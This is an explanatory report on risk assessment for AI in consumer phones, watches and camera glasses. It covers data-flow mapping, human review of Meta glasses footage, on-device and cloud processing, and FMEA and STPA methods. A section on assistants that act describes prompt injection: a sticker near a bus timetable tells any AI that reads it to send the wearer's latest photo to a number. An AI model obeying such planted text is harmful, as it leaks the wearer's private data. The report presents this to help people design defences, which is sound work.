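# Risk assessment for AI in consumer phones and wearables, and where traditional methods fall short

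## The devices, and what a risk assessment is

Phones, watches, rings, earbuds and glasses now come with artificial intelligence, either as small models that run on the device or as a connection to larger ones in a data centre. Many of them also sense their surroundings all day. A risk assessment is an organised way to find out how such a product could hurt someone, judge how likely and how bad that would be, and decide what to do about it. Engineers have done this for machinery and medical equipment for decades, and privacy lawyers have their own version. Both versions were developed for products and databases that mostly stay in one place and do a job specified in advance. Smart glasses with a microphone are harder to assess because they go wherever the wearer goes.

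### Kinds of device

*Good Intentions, Risky Inventions* (Constantinides, Bogucka and colleagues, 2024) identifies three features that make mobile and wearable products awkward: they sit on or near the body, gather personal information, and do so in the background, unnoticed. Continuous sensing means this kind of collection, by sensors that run for hours or days without the wearer deciding each time to collect data. The wearer is the person who wears or carries the device and accepted its terms. A bystander is anyone the device senses who did not choose the device and may not know about it.

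| Device | Main sensors | What AI does with the data |
|---|---|---|
| Phone | Cameras, microphones, satellite positioning, motion sensors | Transcribes speech, sorts and edits pictures, answers questions |
| Watch or fitness band | Optical pulse sensor, motion sensors, often electrodes and a thermometer | Classifies heart rhythm, estimates sleep, detects falls |
| Ring | Optical pulse sensor, thermometer, motion sensor | Estimates sleep, recovery and menstrual cycle |
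| Earbuds | Microphones, motion sensors, in some models a pulse sensor | Filter noise, translate speech, relay an assistant's answers |
| Camera glasses | Camera, microphones, motion sensors | Describe the scene, read text aloud, answer questions about what is in view |
| Recording pendant or pin | Microphones, often a camera | Transcribes and summarises conversations, answers spoken questions |

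The sensors are mostly simple. An optical pulse sensor shines light into the skin and measures how much comes back, which changes with each heartbeat. A motion sensor registers acceleration and rotation. The model turns these signals into a statement such as "asleep", "fell" or "irregular rhythm". It can also support sensor inference, which means using the collected data to deduce a fact that nobody collected, such as an illness. *All-Seeing AI*, a survey of wearables by the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, gives the example of a person who, with access to combined heart rate, temperature and location data, could work out the wearer's movements, much of their social life and a good deal about their health.

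Camera glasses look ordinary and contain a camera, microphones and usually an AI assistant. Most have a recording light, meant to show other people that the camera is on. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (Gao, Sui and colleagues, 2026) reviews 163 papers on smart glasses in general, 63% of them from 2024 or later, and defines the category by five features. The device is shaped like normal eyewear, carries sensors in the frame or lenses, computes or connects to something that does, suits everyday wear in public, and leaves the wearer's view of the world open. An assessor could treat these features as a first list of concerns. Other people have little chance of noticing glasses that pass for normal eyewear and go everywhere. The face is also an unusually informative place for sensors, which can pick up eye movements, head motion and signals from the body there, as well as sights and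 sounds. Gao and colleagues also propose research on systems that understand the wearer over time and offer help unprompted, both of which would need more sensing than the glasses now on sale provide.

The categories are not stable. RTÉ mentions reports that Apple is developing earbuds with cameras, but it is unclear whether the cameras would face outward or use infrared to measure the wearer's pulse. An assessor would treat these as two different products, although both might have "camera" on their parts lists.

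Few of these devices work alone. A wearable usually sends its data through a phone, where other apps may be able to read it if the wearer has given them permission. *Smart Glasses Surge* (2026), an analysis by the market research firm IDC, notes that Meta's Ray-Ban glasses need a phone for full functionality and that the rival products from Google, Samsung and Snap also need one.

### How many there are

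Phones outsell everything else in the table. IDC's *Worldwide Wearable Device Market, Q2 2026* (2026) forecasts shipments of about 625 million wearables of all kinds in 2026, only 1.7% more than in 2025. The watch market is mature. TechNode's *IDC: Global wrist-worn device shipments fall 4.3%* (2026) reports that IDC counted shipments of 37.08 million smartwatches and 10.92 million fitness bands in the second quarter of 2026.

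In the United States, 37% of adults have a smartwatch, according to a February 2026 survey in Pew Research Center's *Just under half of adults under 50 have a smartwatch* (2026). Ownership is 44% among people under 50 and 24% among those 65 and over, although older people are more likely to have the heart rhythm disorders that some watches look for. TechTarget reported on a Rock Health survey of 8,000 US adults in December 2025, in which 46% owned a wearable and more than half said they had discussed its data with a healthcare provider.

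Glasses are a much smaller market, but it has grown very fast. EssilorLuxottica, which makes Ray-Ban frames, sold more than 7 million AI glasses across all its brands in 2025, according to its *Q4/Full Year 2025 Results* (2026). RTÉ attributes all 7 million to Ray-Ban Meta glasses and compares them with 2 million "sold in 2024". But EssilorLuxottica's *Q4/FY 2024 Results* (2025) give 2 million as the total since launch, so sales in 2024 alone were lower and the increase was larger than RTÉ's comparison implies.

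Estimates of the AI glasses market in 2026 vary between research firms, presumably because they define the category differently. Telecompaper's *Over 4 mln AI glasses ship in H1, Meta takes 80%* (2026) reports Omdia's estimate that 4.2 million AI glasses shipped in the first half, more than double the year before, with Meta taking over 80%. Counterpoint's *Global AI Glasses Shipments Surge 263% YoY in H1 2026* (Tang, 2026) reports that the market more than tripled over the same period and that 96% of the glasses had no display. Meta's share of those display-less glasses was 94%, according to Counterpoint figures cited in *The smart glasses market has more than doubled in the last year* (Horne, 2026). IDC gives Meta 69% for the first quarter, but of a wider market that includes display glasses. IDC expects 13.6 million display-less glasses to ship in 2026 and 27.3 million in 2030, though an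 October 2026 Reuters story published by KSL, *Ray-Ban maker's shares jump as strong eyewear sales temper AI glasses worries*, reported that sales of the Ray-Ban Meta glasses slowed in the third quarter.

All of these numbers are only rough guides to how many people a product could affect. Shipment figures include glasses that are unsold or unused. They also leave out bystanders, and there may be dozens of them around a single pair of camera glasses on a commuter train.

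### An invented pair of glasses and a watch

The steps of an assessment are easier to follow with one example product. The example here is an invented set of camera glasses and a watch, sold by a single maker. All numbers for it are illustrative.

The glasses have a camera, microphones, small speakers in the arms, a motion sensor and a recording light, but no display. The wearer can press a button to take photos or video. A small model on the glasses continuously processes sound to detect the wake word, the phrase that starts the assistant. When it detects the phrase, the glasses take a picture and send it and the wearer's spoken question through the phone to a large model in the cloud. The answer comes back as speech. This is hybrid processing, which splits the work between the wearable, the phone and cloud servers.

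The watch has an optical pulse sensor and a motion sensor. Periodically, when the wearer's arm is still, a model checks whether the heartbeat is regular. If several checks in a row look irregular, the watch raises an alert, because an irregular heartbeat can be a sign of atrial fibrillation, a rhythm disorder that makes strokes more likely. The model runs on the watch itself, which is called on-device processing, so the raw pulse data doesn't have to leave the watch.

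Suppose the maker has sold one million sets, and that each owner wears the glasses for ten hours a day and asks ten questions, while the watch makes 20 checks. Each day, the microphones then run for a total of ten million hours, the cloud model receives ten million pictures, and the watches make 20 million judgements about people's hearts. The maker briefly states the intended use of each device, meaning what it is for. The glasses are for "hands-free photos and answers", and the watch is for "notifying adults of a possible irregular rhythm", though the maker adds that it does not diagnose anything.

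### Hazard, harm, risk and the usual cycle

Harm is injury or loss. A hazard is a possible source of harm. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be.

One hazard on the watch is that the model can misjudge a heart rhythm. A wearer with palpitations might put off seeing a doctor because the watch gave no alert, and then have a stroke. Another might spend a frightened night in hospital after a false alarm. The first harm is grave and, one hopes, rare, while the second is milder and probably far more common. An assessor can therefore learn little about either risk from a single accuracy figure for the model. Distinguishing hazard, harm and risk also helps with vaguer worries. "Privacy" is a poor entry in a list of hazards because nobody can estimate its likelihood or design a safeguard against it. "The cloud service keeps pictures that show bank cards" is a hazard, and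 the theft that might follow is a harm.

The names of the steps differ between standards, but the cycle usually begins with scope. The assessor writes down what the product is, what it is for, whom it could affect and where the analysis stops. For the hypothetical glasses, that boundary is debatable. The phone app surely belongs inside it, but the cloud model may come from another company, and other apps on the phone may have access to the pictures.

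Next, the assessor identifies hazards by going through the device's parts, uses and foreseeable misuses. The list should include more than data leaks. Constantinides and colleagues note that wearables can cause skin irritation and allergic reactions, through nickel in metal parts or moisture under the device, and that models trained mostly on data from white people may work less well for others. RTÉ adds that constant notifications can be dangerously distracting, and that people who become fixated on their activity targets can feel anxiety or shame.

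The third step is to estimate how likely and how severe each harm is. The evidence may be test results, complaints about similar products, medical studies or, where there is nothing better, expert judgement. Many assessors score likelihood and severity on short scales, say from one to five, and place each harm on a grid.

Somebody then has to decide which risks are acceptable, ideally against a threshold that the maker fixed before seeing the scores. Constantinides and colleagues argue for assessing benefits together with risks, because this helps to show which risks are worth taking and which safeguards deserve priority. For a blind wearer of camera glasses, an assistant that reads road signs aloud can be, as RTÉ puts it, "a game changer". But adding benefits and risks together on one grid hides the fact that the wearer gets the benefit while the bystander carries part of the risk.

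For the risks that are too high, the maker adds safeguards. Conventionally, the first choice is to design the hazard out, for example by leaving out the camera. The second is to build in protection, such as a camera that stops working when someone covers its recording light. The third and weakest is to rely on warnings and instructions, such as an instruction in the manual to tell people when they are being filmed. The assessor then estimates the risk again, since a safeguard can fail or create a new hazard. For example, if the watch waits for a larger number of irregular checks before it raises an alert, it will frighten fewer healthy people but miss more sick ones.

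The last step is to monitor the product in use, through complaints, returns, fault reports and new research, and to revisit the earlier steps when a problem emerges. For wearables, even the earlier steps have often been patchy. Constantinides and colleagues describe past assessments of AI in mobile and wearable devices as sporadic, dependent on costly experts and largely confined to research papers, with most covering only one or a few uses.

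### Six assumptions

More assessments would help, but established methods may also not suit these devices. People who use methods from safety engineering, security or data protection tend to make the same six assumptions. These assumptions fit the invented watch, which has one narrow medical job, better than they fit the glasses.

1. The system has clear edges. The glasses cannot answer a question without a phone and a cloud model, so a failure may begin in equipment that the maker neither built nor controls.
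2. There is one intended use. A camera joined to a general-purpose assistant will read a menu, comment on a rash or guess at a stranger's job, whatever the maker had in mind.
3. The user is informed. The wearer tapped "accept" once, perhaps a year ago, and the person across the table never saw the terms at all.
4. Collection happens at distinct moments. Sensors that run from morning to night leave no obvious point at which anyone could stop and ask whether this particular hour should be on record.
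5. The function stays the same. An update to the cloud model can change what the assistant says about a picture overnight, while the glasses on the wearer's nose look exactly as they did.
6. The maker can see failures. A watch that misses an irregular rhythm produces no alert and therefore usually no complaint, and if the pulse data never leave the wrist, the maker has nothing to check afterwards.

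## Tracing where data is processed: device, phone or cloud

Much of the risk in a wearable depends on where its data go, which a parts list doesn't show. Two pairs of glasses with identical cameras can pose very different risks if one uses the phone to describe a picture and the other sends the picture to a data centre, where somebody may later look at it. An assessor therefore needs a data-flow map before listing hazards. This map records each kind of data the product collects and everywhere the data end up.

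### Drawing the map

The map of where data is processed can be a diagram or a table. Starting from the sensors usually works better than starting from the privacy policy, because the policy describes what the maker may do rather than what the product does. For each sensor, the assessor records what switches it on, where the model that uses its data runs, what data leaves the device, who receives it and how long they keep it. The answers come from design documents, supplier contracts and tests in which an engineer monitors network traffic while using the product.

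Here is a first draft for the invented glasses and watch. The storage periods are illustrative.

| Data | What switches collection on | Where the model runs | What leaves the device | Who receives it | How long it stays there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound around the glasses | Putting the glasses on | Glasses | Nothing, until the model detects the wake word | Nobody | Two seconds, in the glasses' memory |
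| Spoken question and picture | The wake word | Cloud | A recording and one picture per question | Phone app, the maker's servers, the company that runs the cloud model | 30 days on the servers |
| Photos and video | The button | No model | The whole file | Phone, and a backup service if the wearer uses one | Until the wearer deletes it |
| Pulse and arm movement | A timer, when the arm is still | Watch | No raw data | Nobody | One day, on the watch |
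| Irregular rhythm alert | Several irregular checks in a row | Watch | Time and result | Phone app, and any health app with permission | Until the wearer deletes it |
| Fault reports | A crash | No model | Technical logs, possibly with a scrap of audio | The maker and a company that analyses crashes | 90 days |

Where the model runs and what leaves the device have separate columns because data can leave a device even when the model runs on it. NCC Group's *Security Risks of AI Hardware for Personal and Edge Computing Devices* (2024), which the security consultancy wrote for Google, counts a model as local if the computation happens on the device that receives the query, and warns that this doesn't necessarily confine the data to that device. The watch's model, for example, never sends pulse readings anywhere, but the alert goes to the phone and perhaps to other apps, and most people would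 learn more from the alert than from the raw signal.

The second row of the trigger column should read "the wake word, or any sound that the model mistakes for it". Suppose each pair of glasses wakes by mistake once every ten days. With a million wearers, the cloud model would receive 100,000 pictures a day that nobody meant to take.

The hardest part is identifying everyone who receives the data. A network test shows the first server that the data reach, but not who has access to them after that. A supplier may have suppliers of its own, or an engineer may open a log to investigate a fault. A company may also pay people to look at samples to improve its model, as happened with the best-selling camera glasses on the market.

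### The reviewers in Nairobi

In February 2026, the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten reported that workers in Nairobi, Kenya, were viewing pictures and video from Meta's glasses. They worked for Sama, an outsourcing company that Meta paid to label data for training its models to interpret what the glasses capture. Gioino (2026), in *Meta promised it wouldn’t spy on you with its AI smart glasses*, quotes one worker: "We see everything, from living rooms to naked bodies." Workers also described seeing credit card numbers, financial documents and people using the toilet. In one case, glasses on a bedside table had captured the owner's partner without the partner's consent.

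This footage came from only one function of the glasses. According to UploadVR's *Subcontractors See Intimate Meta AI Visual Queries From Smart Glasses*, ordinary photos and videos sync to the wearer's phone, and neither Meta nor its contractors view them. The reviewers saw pictures taken for the assistant, because Meta sends a portion of the assistant's answers to people who rate them. When the feature arrived in early 2024, the wearer had to say "Hey Meta, look and tell me" to trigger a picture. Late that year, Meta let the assistant infer from the question whether it needed one. UploadVR argues that this made unintended pictures far more likely when the glasses misheard something as "Hey Meta". A data-flow map from early 2024 would therefore have shown the wrong trigger by the end of the year, even though the hardware was the same.

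Meta replied that it sometimes uses contractors to review what people share with its assistant, as its privacy policy states, and that it first filters the data to protect people's privacy. The filter blurs faces and number plates, but *Eyes Wide Open?*, a summary of the case by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, reports that workers said it frequently failed. Even a perfect face filter would leave a bank card or a naked body visible, so an assessor who wrote "anonymised before review" in the map would be recording what Meta intends rather than what reviewers see.

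Reports conflict on whether wearers had a choice. Gioino writes that the footage came from users who had opted in to sharing data for AI training, while UploadVR says that Meta's assistant offers no way to opt out. The technology news site The Decoder describes a privacy policy under which Meta stores voice recordings for product improvement only with active consent, but says that separate terms cover the AI features. Under those terms, the assistant can process speech, text, images and sometimes video, users can't turn this processing off, and Meta can share the data with third parties. The reports may describe different settings. If so, sound and pictures need separate rows in the map, even though the wearer sends them together in one question.

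An assessor could have anticipated human review. UploadVR notes that Amazon, Google and Apple have also used people to check their assistants' work, and that the press exposed the practice at Amazon and Apple in 2019. Apple then made review of Siri conversations opt-in, and Google lets users of its Gemini assistant opt out.

Meta ended its contract with Sama less than two months after the investigation appeared, and 1,108 employees received redundancy notices, according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw what its glasses*. Meta said that Sama didn't meet its standards, which Sama denied. Perrigo (2026) reported in November, in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*, that Sama was winding down and liquidating its assets. Anyone assessing the glasses now would have to find out who reviews the footage instead and what happened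 to any copies Sama held.

Stephenson Harwood reports that Britain's data protection regulator called the allegations "concerning" and asked Meta for information. A class action in California also accuses Meta of advertising the glasses as "designed for privacy, controlled by you" while sending recordings to contractors. Hong (2026) reports in *‘Feeding the beast’* that the plaintiffs added bystanders to the case in August. Meta told Hong that it disagreed with the allegations and would fight them. As of September, nobody had proved them in court.

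The map for the invented glasses therefore needs a seventh row, for review by people. Suppose the cloud company picks one question in 10,000 at random and sends it to a contractor. The reviewers would see about 1,000 pictures a day, around ten of them from accidental activations. Over a year, strangers would look at more than 3,600 pictures that nobody meant to take.

### What changes when the model moves

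If the model ran on the phone, the pictures wouldn't have to reach a server, and the reviewers might never see them. This is the main argument for on-device processing, and it is strong. But processing on the phone also changes other risks and makes some of them worse.

| | On-device | Hybrid | Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure of raw data | Raw data can stay put, though results and backups may travel | Some raw data travel, and several machines may hold copies | Everything that the model needs travels |
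| Theft of the device | A thief may find stored data and results | A thief may find recent data and an open account | Less data on the device, but an open account may lead to the rest |
| Extraction of the model | The attacker has the file and plenty of time | The small model is exposed, the large one much less so | The attacker can usually only send queries and study the answers |
| Speed of security fixes | Slow, because each device must install an update | Fast on the servers, slow elsewhere | Fast, because the operator changes one service |
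| Quality of the model | Limited by memory, heat and battery | A small model handles easy tasks and a large one the rest | Can use the largest models |
| Noticing misuse | The maker sees very little | The maker sees only what reaches its servers | The operator can look for patterns, if it keeps records |

If the maker of the invented glasses moved its picture model from the cloud to the phone, its servers would no longer receive ten million pictures a day, so a single break-in there could no longer expose a million people's pictures. The assistant would also work without a signal. But each of the million phones would now hold a copy of the model. If someone found a dangerous flaw in it and 80% of owners installed the fix within a month (an illustrative figure), 200,000 phones would still be running the flawed version at the end of that month.

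When the model runs on the phone, the maker also can't see how people use the product. If a wearer asks a cloud assistant about strangers' name badges all day, the operator might notice the pattern, but a maker whose model runs on the phone has no record of those questions. Detecting misuse therefore conflicts with protecting privacy, because the records that reveal misuse also contain private pictures. I expect many makers to compromise by counting events on the device and collecting only the totals, but a count of questions doesn't show what someone asked.

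Quality is harder to judge in general. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey*, describe the usual ways to fit a language model onto a phone. Developers can remove its less important parts, store its numbers less precisely, or train a small model to imitate a large one. All of these aim to preserve as much of the original performance as possible, but the loss depends on the task. Checking whether a pulse is regular doesn't require a general-purpose model, so the watch probably loses little by working alone. Lost quality matters more when a small model describes a street to a blind wearer, because a worse description could lead to an injury. The assessor should ask for test results from the compressed version that the maker ships.

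The NCC Group report was an early attempt to set out these trade-offs. Google commissioned it in April and May 2024, when makers were starting to put AI buttons and dedicated AI chips into personal devices. NCC Group reviewed published research and built a threat model, which lists what is worth protecting, who might attack it and where they could get in. The things to protect on the device were the model, the user's data and the separation between different people's accounts. The possible attackers were developers of malware or spyware, and users who wanted to disable the model's filters. They could get in through the software that talks to the graphics chip, through the device's storage or through physical access to the hardware.

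NCC Group found that local processing can improve privacy, speed and availability, but that the chips and their software give attackers more to target. It also warned against tying an assistant to a single AI company, because the user then can't switch to another when someone discovers a flaw. It recommended splitting one model's work across several machines only where privacy and integrity are not critical, or where one organisation owns every machine. Splitting a model between the wearer's phone and another company's servers would meet neither condition.

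Most of this is still valid, but the list of things to protect was clearly made for phones and laptops. It includes the user's data and the company's model but not bystanders in front of the camera, so an assessor using it for smart glasses would have to add them.

### Protected hardware on phones

On-device processing makes the model and the data easier to attack, because both sit on a machine that an attacker can get hold of. Researchers have worked on this weakness since 2024. Encrypting the model file isn't enough, because the phone has to decrypt it to use it, and an attacker who controls the operating system can then copy it from memory. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which most mobile apps didn't protect their models at all.

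Many phones already contain a possible solution. TrustZone, a feature of the Arm processors in most of them, divides the hardware into a normal world, which runs the operating system and apps, and a secure world, which the normal world can't read. Phones typically use the secure world for small jobs such as managing encryption keys, but a language model needs far more memory. A model with eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) takes up about 8 gigabytes even when compressed, and TrustZone needs that memory in a few unbroken blocks. The secure world also normally can't use the neural processing unit (NPU), the part of the chip that runs models quickly.

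In tests by Wang and colleagues, the obvious approach was too slow for an assistant, taking almost three minutes before it could start answering. Preparing an eight-billion-parameter model in the secure world took 11.6 seconds on their test board, and the ordinary processor then needed 164 seconds to read a prompt of 512 tokens, or pieces of text.

TZ-LLM makes two changes. It loads the model piece by piece, in the order the computation needs, so that the chip can start on the first pieces while the rest are still loading. It also lets both worlds share the NPU, using a driver of about 1,000 lines of code on the secure side instead of the full 60,000. The resulting slowdown is small enough for most uses. Compared with the same models outside the secure world, the first piece of the answer took on average 5.2% to 28.3% longer to appear, depending on the model and test, and the text after that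 came out 1.3% to 4.9% more slowly.

*FlexServe*, by Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), lets the normal operating system allocate memory but stops it from reading the parts that the model is using. It does this with an extra layer of memory management. Wang and colleagues had tested and rejected such a layer because it slowed ordinary apps by 2.0% on average and by up to 9.8%, and because it didn't stop other components from reading memory directly. Wu and colleagues switch the layer on only while the protected model is working, and block direct access by other components separately. FlexServe produced the first piece of an answer 10.05 times faster than a simple TrustZone design and 2.44 times faster than an improved one, while other apps kept 97.2% of their normal performance.

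The two systems' figures are not comparable, because TZ-LLM's percentages measure overhead relative to an unprotected model, while FlexServe's speedups are relative to slower protected designs. Both systems are also prototypes on development boards, and glasses have far less room for memory and a battery than phones.

What each system protects matters more for a risk assessment. TZ-LLM is designed to stop people from stealing the model, which mainly matters to the company that paid to train it. FlexServe is also designed to protect the user's prompts and the model's answers, but it can't do so when the request comes from an app in the normal world, where a compromised operating system can read the request before it reaches the model. The phone app for the invented glasses would be such an app, so spyware on the phone could still collect the pictures even if the maker truthfully said that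 the model runs in protected hardware.

Both papers exclude physical attacks and side-channel attacks, in which someone deduces secrets from signs such as power use or timing. This is reasonable for research on operating systems, but an assessor can't exclude those attacks just because the papers did, since people leave watches in changing rooms and phones in taxis.

### Servers that outsiders can inspect

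Some models are too large for any phone. For these, Apple tries to make the cloud behave more like a device. Its Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024, handles requests too hard for the models on the phone. In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that part of this system would run outside Apple's own data centres for the first time. Simple requests stay on the device, harder ones go to Apple's servers, and the most demanding go to Nvidia chips in Google's cloud. According to The Next Web, the new version of Siri uses a model with 1.2 trillion parameters that Apple built on Google's Gemini technology. That is about 150 times the size of the models in the phone experiments.

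Apple sets five requirements for these servers. They must keep nothing from a request after answering it, and they must enforce this technically rather than rely on staff to follow a rule. No one, not even an administrator, may have privileged access to a running server. An attacker must not be able to steer a particular person's requests to a chosen machine. Outside researchers must be able to check the software. Before a phone sends anything, it requires cryptographic proof that the server is running software Apple has approved.

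The last requirement is unusual. Apple says it publishes the software that the servers run, provides tools for studying it and gives researchers access to live servers in a research mode. If a similar arrangement had covered Meta's glasses, outsiders could have looked for the path data took from the assistant to the reviewers, instead of relying on what the company chose to write in its privacy policy.

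Outsiders can't confirm everything, though. Apple said that the Google servers would get the full set of protections only gradually, over a summer preview period. *Private Cloud Compute and the Trust Infrastructure Behind Apple's OS 27* (Wondrasek, 2026) describes a flaw that researchers at Sentry found in the server start-up software. It let an attacker write files with full control during start-up. The cryptographic proof covered the installed software but missed some of the configuration files, so a server could pass the check with altered settings. Apple fixed the flaw and paid $150,000 for the report, and Wondrasek found no indication that anyone had used it against users. I think the case is partly a failure of the system and partly evidence that outside inspection works, and that assessors who call a system "verifiable" should always state which parts someone has verified.

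A split like Apple's also complicates the data-flow map. Wondrasek explains that the same feature can run on the phone for a short request and in the cloud for a longer one, since the phone's model can take in about 4,000 tokens at once and the largest cloud model about 32,000. A request to summarise text can therefore follow two different data flows, depending on the text's length. The map needs a row for each, and the rule that decides between them. An assessor who tests the feature only with short notes would wrongly conclude that nothing leaves the phone.

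These servers don't store requests, so their operator, like the maker of a model that runs on the phone, can't check past requests for misuse.

### Assistants that read and act

So far the map covers only data leaving the device. Newer assistants also act on what they read from the screen or camera view, by sending a message, changing a calendar or buying something in an app. This adds a flow in the other direction, from what the assistant reads to what it does on the wearer's behalf.

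The best-known danger is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model will read. A language model receives the wearer's request and the text on the page or in the picture as one stream of input, and it has no fully reliable way to tell which part to follow. In 2024, NCC Group called the problem inherent in the design of language models and said security researchers were still struggling to find a perfect solution. *Mitigate AI risks in your app*, Google's guidance for Android developers, warns that a successful attack can make a model reveal sensitive data or carry out unintended actions.

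Camera glasses make it unusually easy for an attacker to plant an instruction for the assistant, because a poster in view of the camera is enough, whereas planting one in someone's email requires their address. Suppose the maker of the invented glasses lets the assistant send messages. A wearer at a bus stop asks when the next bus leaves, and the glasses take a picture of the timetable. A sticker beside it carries an instruction for any AI that reads it to send the wearer's latest photo to a certain number. A well-designed assistant should ignore the sticker, but the maker can't test every possible sticker, and one that works would affect everyone who asks about that bus.

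Moving the model onto the phone doesn't remove this risk, since a local model reads the same sticker. It may even make an attack harder to stop, because a cloud operator might notice thousands of glasses sending the same strange text and block it within hours. Xu and colleagues add that training a model on examples of attacks, a common defence, takes a lot of computing power and may not be feasible on phones.

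An assistant can also make mistakes with no attacker involved, such as picking the wrong Anna from the contacts or booking an appointment for the wrong Tuesday. If each of the million wearers asks for one action a day and the assistant gets 99.9% of them right, it will still get 1,000 wrong every day. Most of those mistakes will be trivial, but a few might send a medical question to an employer. The Android guidance calls the underlying problem excessive agency, meaning the model can do more than is safe. It makes developers responsible for safeguards such as asking for consent, checking the model's output and limiting what it can access.

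Consent is a weak safeguard on glasses with no display. A phone can show the message, the photo and the recipient's name before anything is sent. With the invented glasses, the wearer only hears "Shall I send it?", and someone who hears that twenty times a day will soon say yes without thinking. Limits on access look more promising. An assessor can add two columns to the map, one listing the outside material the assistant may read in each flow and the other listing the actions it may then take, and look for rows where both lists are long. The maker could, for example, let the assistant read any material but send photos only to someone the wearer has named aloud in the same request. That would block the attack from the sticker at the bus stop, but it wouldn't stop photos from going to the wrong Anna.

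## Running established risk methods on one device

A data-flow map shows where pictures and pulse readings go, but not what could go wrong along the way. To identify those hazards, an engineer would probably use failure mode and effects analysis, and a medical-device maker the ISO 14971 standard. A security specialist would use threat modelling, and a privacy lawyer would write a data protection impact assessment. These methods produce surprisingly different lists of hazards for the same glasses and watch.

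### Scoring failures from 1 to 10

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) breaks a product into parts or functions. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) describes the steps. The assessor lists what each part or function should do, how it could fail and what the effect would be. The assessor then scores, from 1 to 10, how severe the effect is, how often the cause occurs and how hard the failure is to detect with existing checks. Multiplying the three scores gives a risk priority number (RPN) between 1 and 1,000, and the team addresses the failures with the highest numbers first.

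Here is part of an FMEA for the invented product. All the scores are illustrative.

| Function | Failure | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Difficulty of detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording light shows that the camera is on | Wearer covers the light | A bystander doesn't know about the video | 7 | 4 | 9 | 252 |
| Wake-word model starts the assistant | It mistakes another phrase for the wake word | The glasses send a picture that nobody meant to take | 5 | 8 | 6 | 240 |
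| Watch notices an irregular rhythm | It misses one | The wearer puts off seeing a doctor | 9 | 3 | 8 | 216 |
| Battery powers the glasses | It overheats | Burns on the wearer's face | 9 | 2 | 3 | 54 |

The covered light gets a 9 for detection because no factory test can predict whether an owner will later tape over it. The battery gets a 3 because routine tests find most bad cells before they ship. If the maker adds a sensor that stops the camera when something covers the light, the occurrence score might fall from 4 to 2, lowering the RPN to 126.

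A severity of 7 fits a typical bystander, who might be embarrassed or angry. If the wearer is stalking the bystander, the video could reveal the bystander's new address, which raises the severity to 10 and the RPN to 10 × 4 × 9 = 360. This is probably still too low, because the occurrence score of 4 is an average over all wearers, and a stalker has a reason to cover the light. With an occurrence score of 9, the RPN for the same glasses would be 810. Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people who assess the social and ethical risks of machine learning in industry, and participants wanted an FMEA to include who each effect falls on.

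### Why multiplying the scores is unsound

The scores are ranks, so they show only order. If an occurrence score of 2 means one in a million and a 4 means one in 10,000, an event scored 4 is a hundred times as likely as one scored 2 but counts only twice as much in the multiplication. Wheeler (2011), in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*, calls the product of three such ranks "nonsense squared".

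There are 1,000 possible combinations of scores but only 120 possible products, so very different problems can share an RPN. Wheeler shows that fifteen combinations give 360, the RPN for the person being stalked. One of them, 4 × 9 × 10, could describe a coating that peels off a third of all frames and that no factory test can predict. *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization in a Failure Modes Effects and Criticality* (2005) points out that small disagreements can also change the result a lot. If someone on the team gives the covered light a 5 for occurrence instead of a 4, its RPN rises by 63, more than the battery's entire score.

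Wheeler would keep the ranks but score them from 1 to 5 and write them side by side as a three-digit code, with severity first. Halving the scores above and rounding up gives 525 for the person being stalked, 524 for the missed rhythm, 512 for the battery, 425 for the covered light with an ordinary bystander and 343 for the accidental picture. The battery is no longer last, which seems right because it can burn a face. One reader of Wheeler's column objected that these codes can mislead too. In the reader's example, a failure coded 811 ranks above one coded 799 because it is one point more severe, although it hardly ever happens and is easy to catch.

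The car industry, a heavy user of FMEA, has moved away from the RPN. In its manual, AIAG (2008), a US industry group, suggested that companies not use the RPN as their main measure of risk. AIAG's later joint handbook with the German car industry association replaces the RPN with an "action priority", according to VDA QMC (2023), the German association's quality centre. Quality Digest describes the action priority as a table that gives most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. Anyone who receives a wearable's FMEA with RPNs in the last column should look at the three separate scores instead.

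A better ranking still wouldn't fix the occurrence scores for the AI parts. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that FMEA suits hardware, where parts fail at random and engineers can measure how often. Software failures are systematic, meaning they have a definite cause and will recur until someone changes the design. The battery can fail at random, but the wake-word model fails systematically. If it mistakes a particular name for the wake word, a wearer who lives with someone of that name may trigger it several times a day, while most wearers never notice a problem. An occurrence score of 8 would be inaccurate for both groups.

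### When every part works

Suppose a wearer leaves the recording light uncovered, presses the button and films a stranger crying at the next table. The button, camera and light all work as designed, so there is no failure to enter in the FMEA.

*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method that covers problems that occur even when nothing has broken. In one example, a rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. When a ferry in Washington state set off with some of these cars aboard, the devices worked as designed and disabled them. Nobody could drive the cars off, and they were stuck until enough tow trucks arrived.

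STPA starts with losses, which can be anything the people affected find unacceptable, including a leak of sensitive information. The assessor then looks for hazards, which are states of the whole system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. "The glasses are recording someone who can't tell" would qualify, whether the cause is tape on the light, bright sunshine or the person being asleep. "The glasses are recording" wouldn't, because recording is what they are for. Leveson and Thomas reject "aircraft in flight" for the same reason. Because the definition assumes the worst case, the assessor also can't average the stalker out among other users.

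Next, the assessor draws a diagram of who controls what and what feedback each person gets. The wearer controls the camera with the button and the wake word. The light gives the bystander feedback, but no arrow runs from the bystander to the camera, so someone who sees the light and objects can only ask the wearer to stop. The assessor can see this gap before the maker has built anything.

The third step is to go through each command and consider four ways in which it could be unsafe. Here they are for the command that starts the camera:

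| Way to be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The command is missing | A blind wearer asks whether the road is clear, and the assistant answers without taking a picture |
| The command itself causes the hazard | The assistant takes a picture in a changing room |
| The timing or order is wrong | The picture comes three seconds late and shows someone who has just walked in |
| The action stops too soon or lasts too long | A video continues after the wearer puts the glasses on a bedside table |

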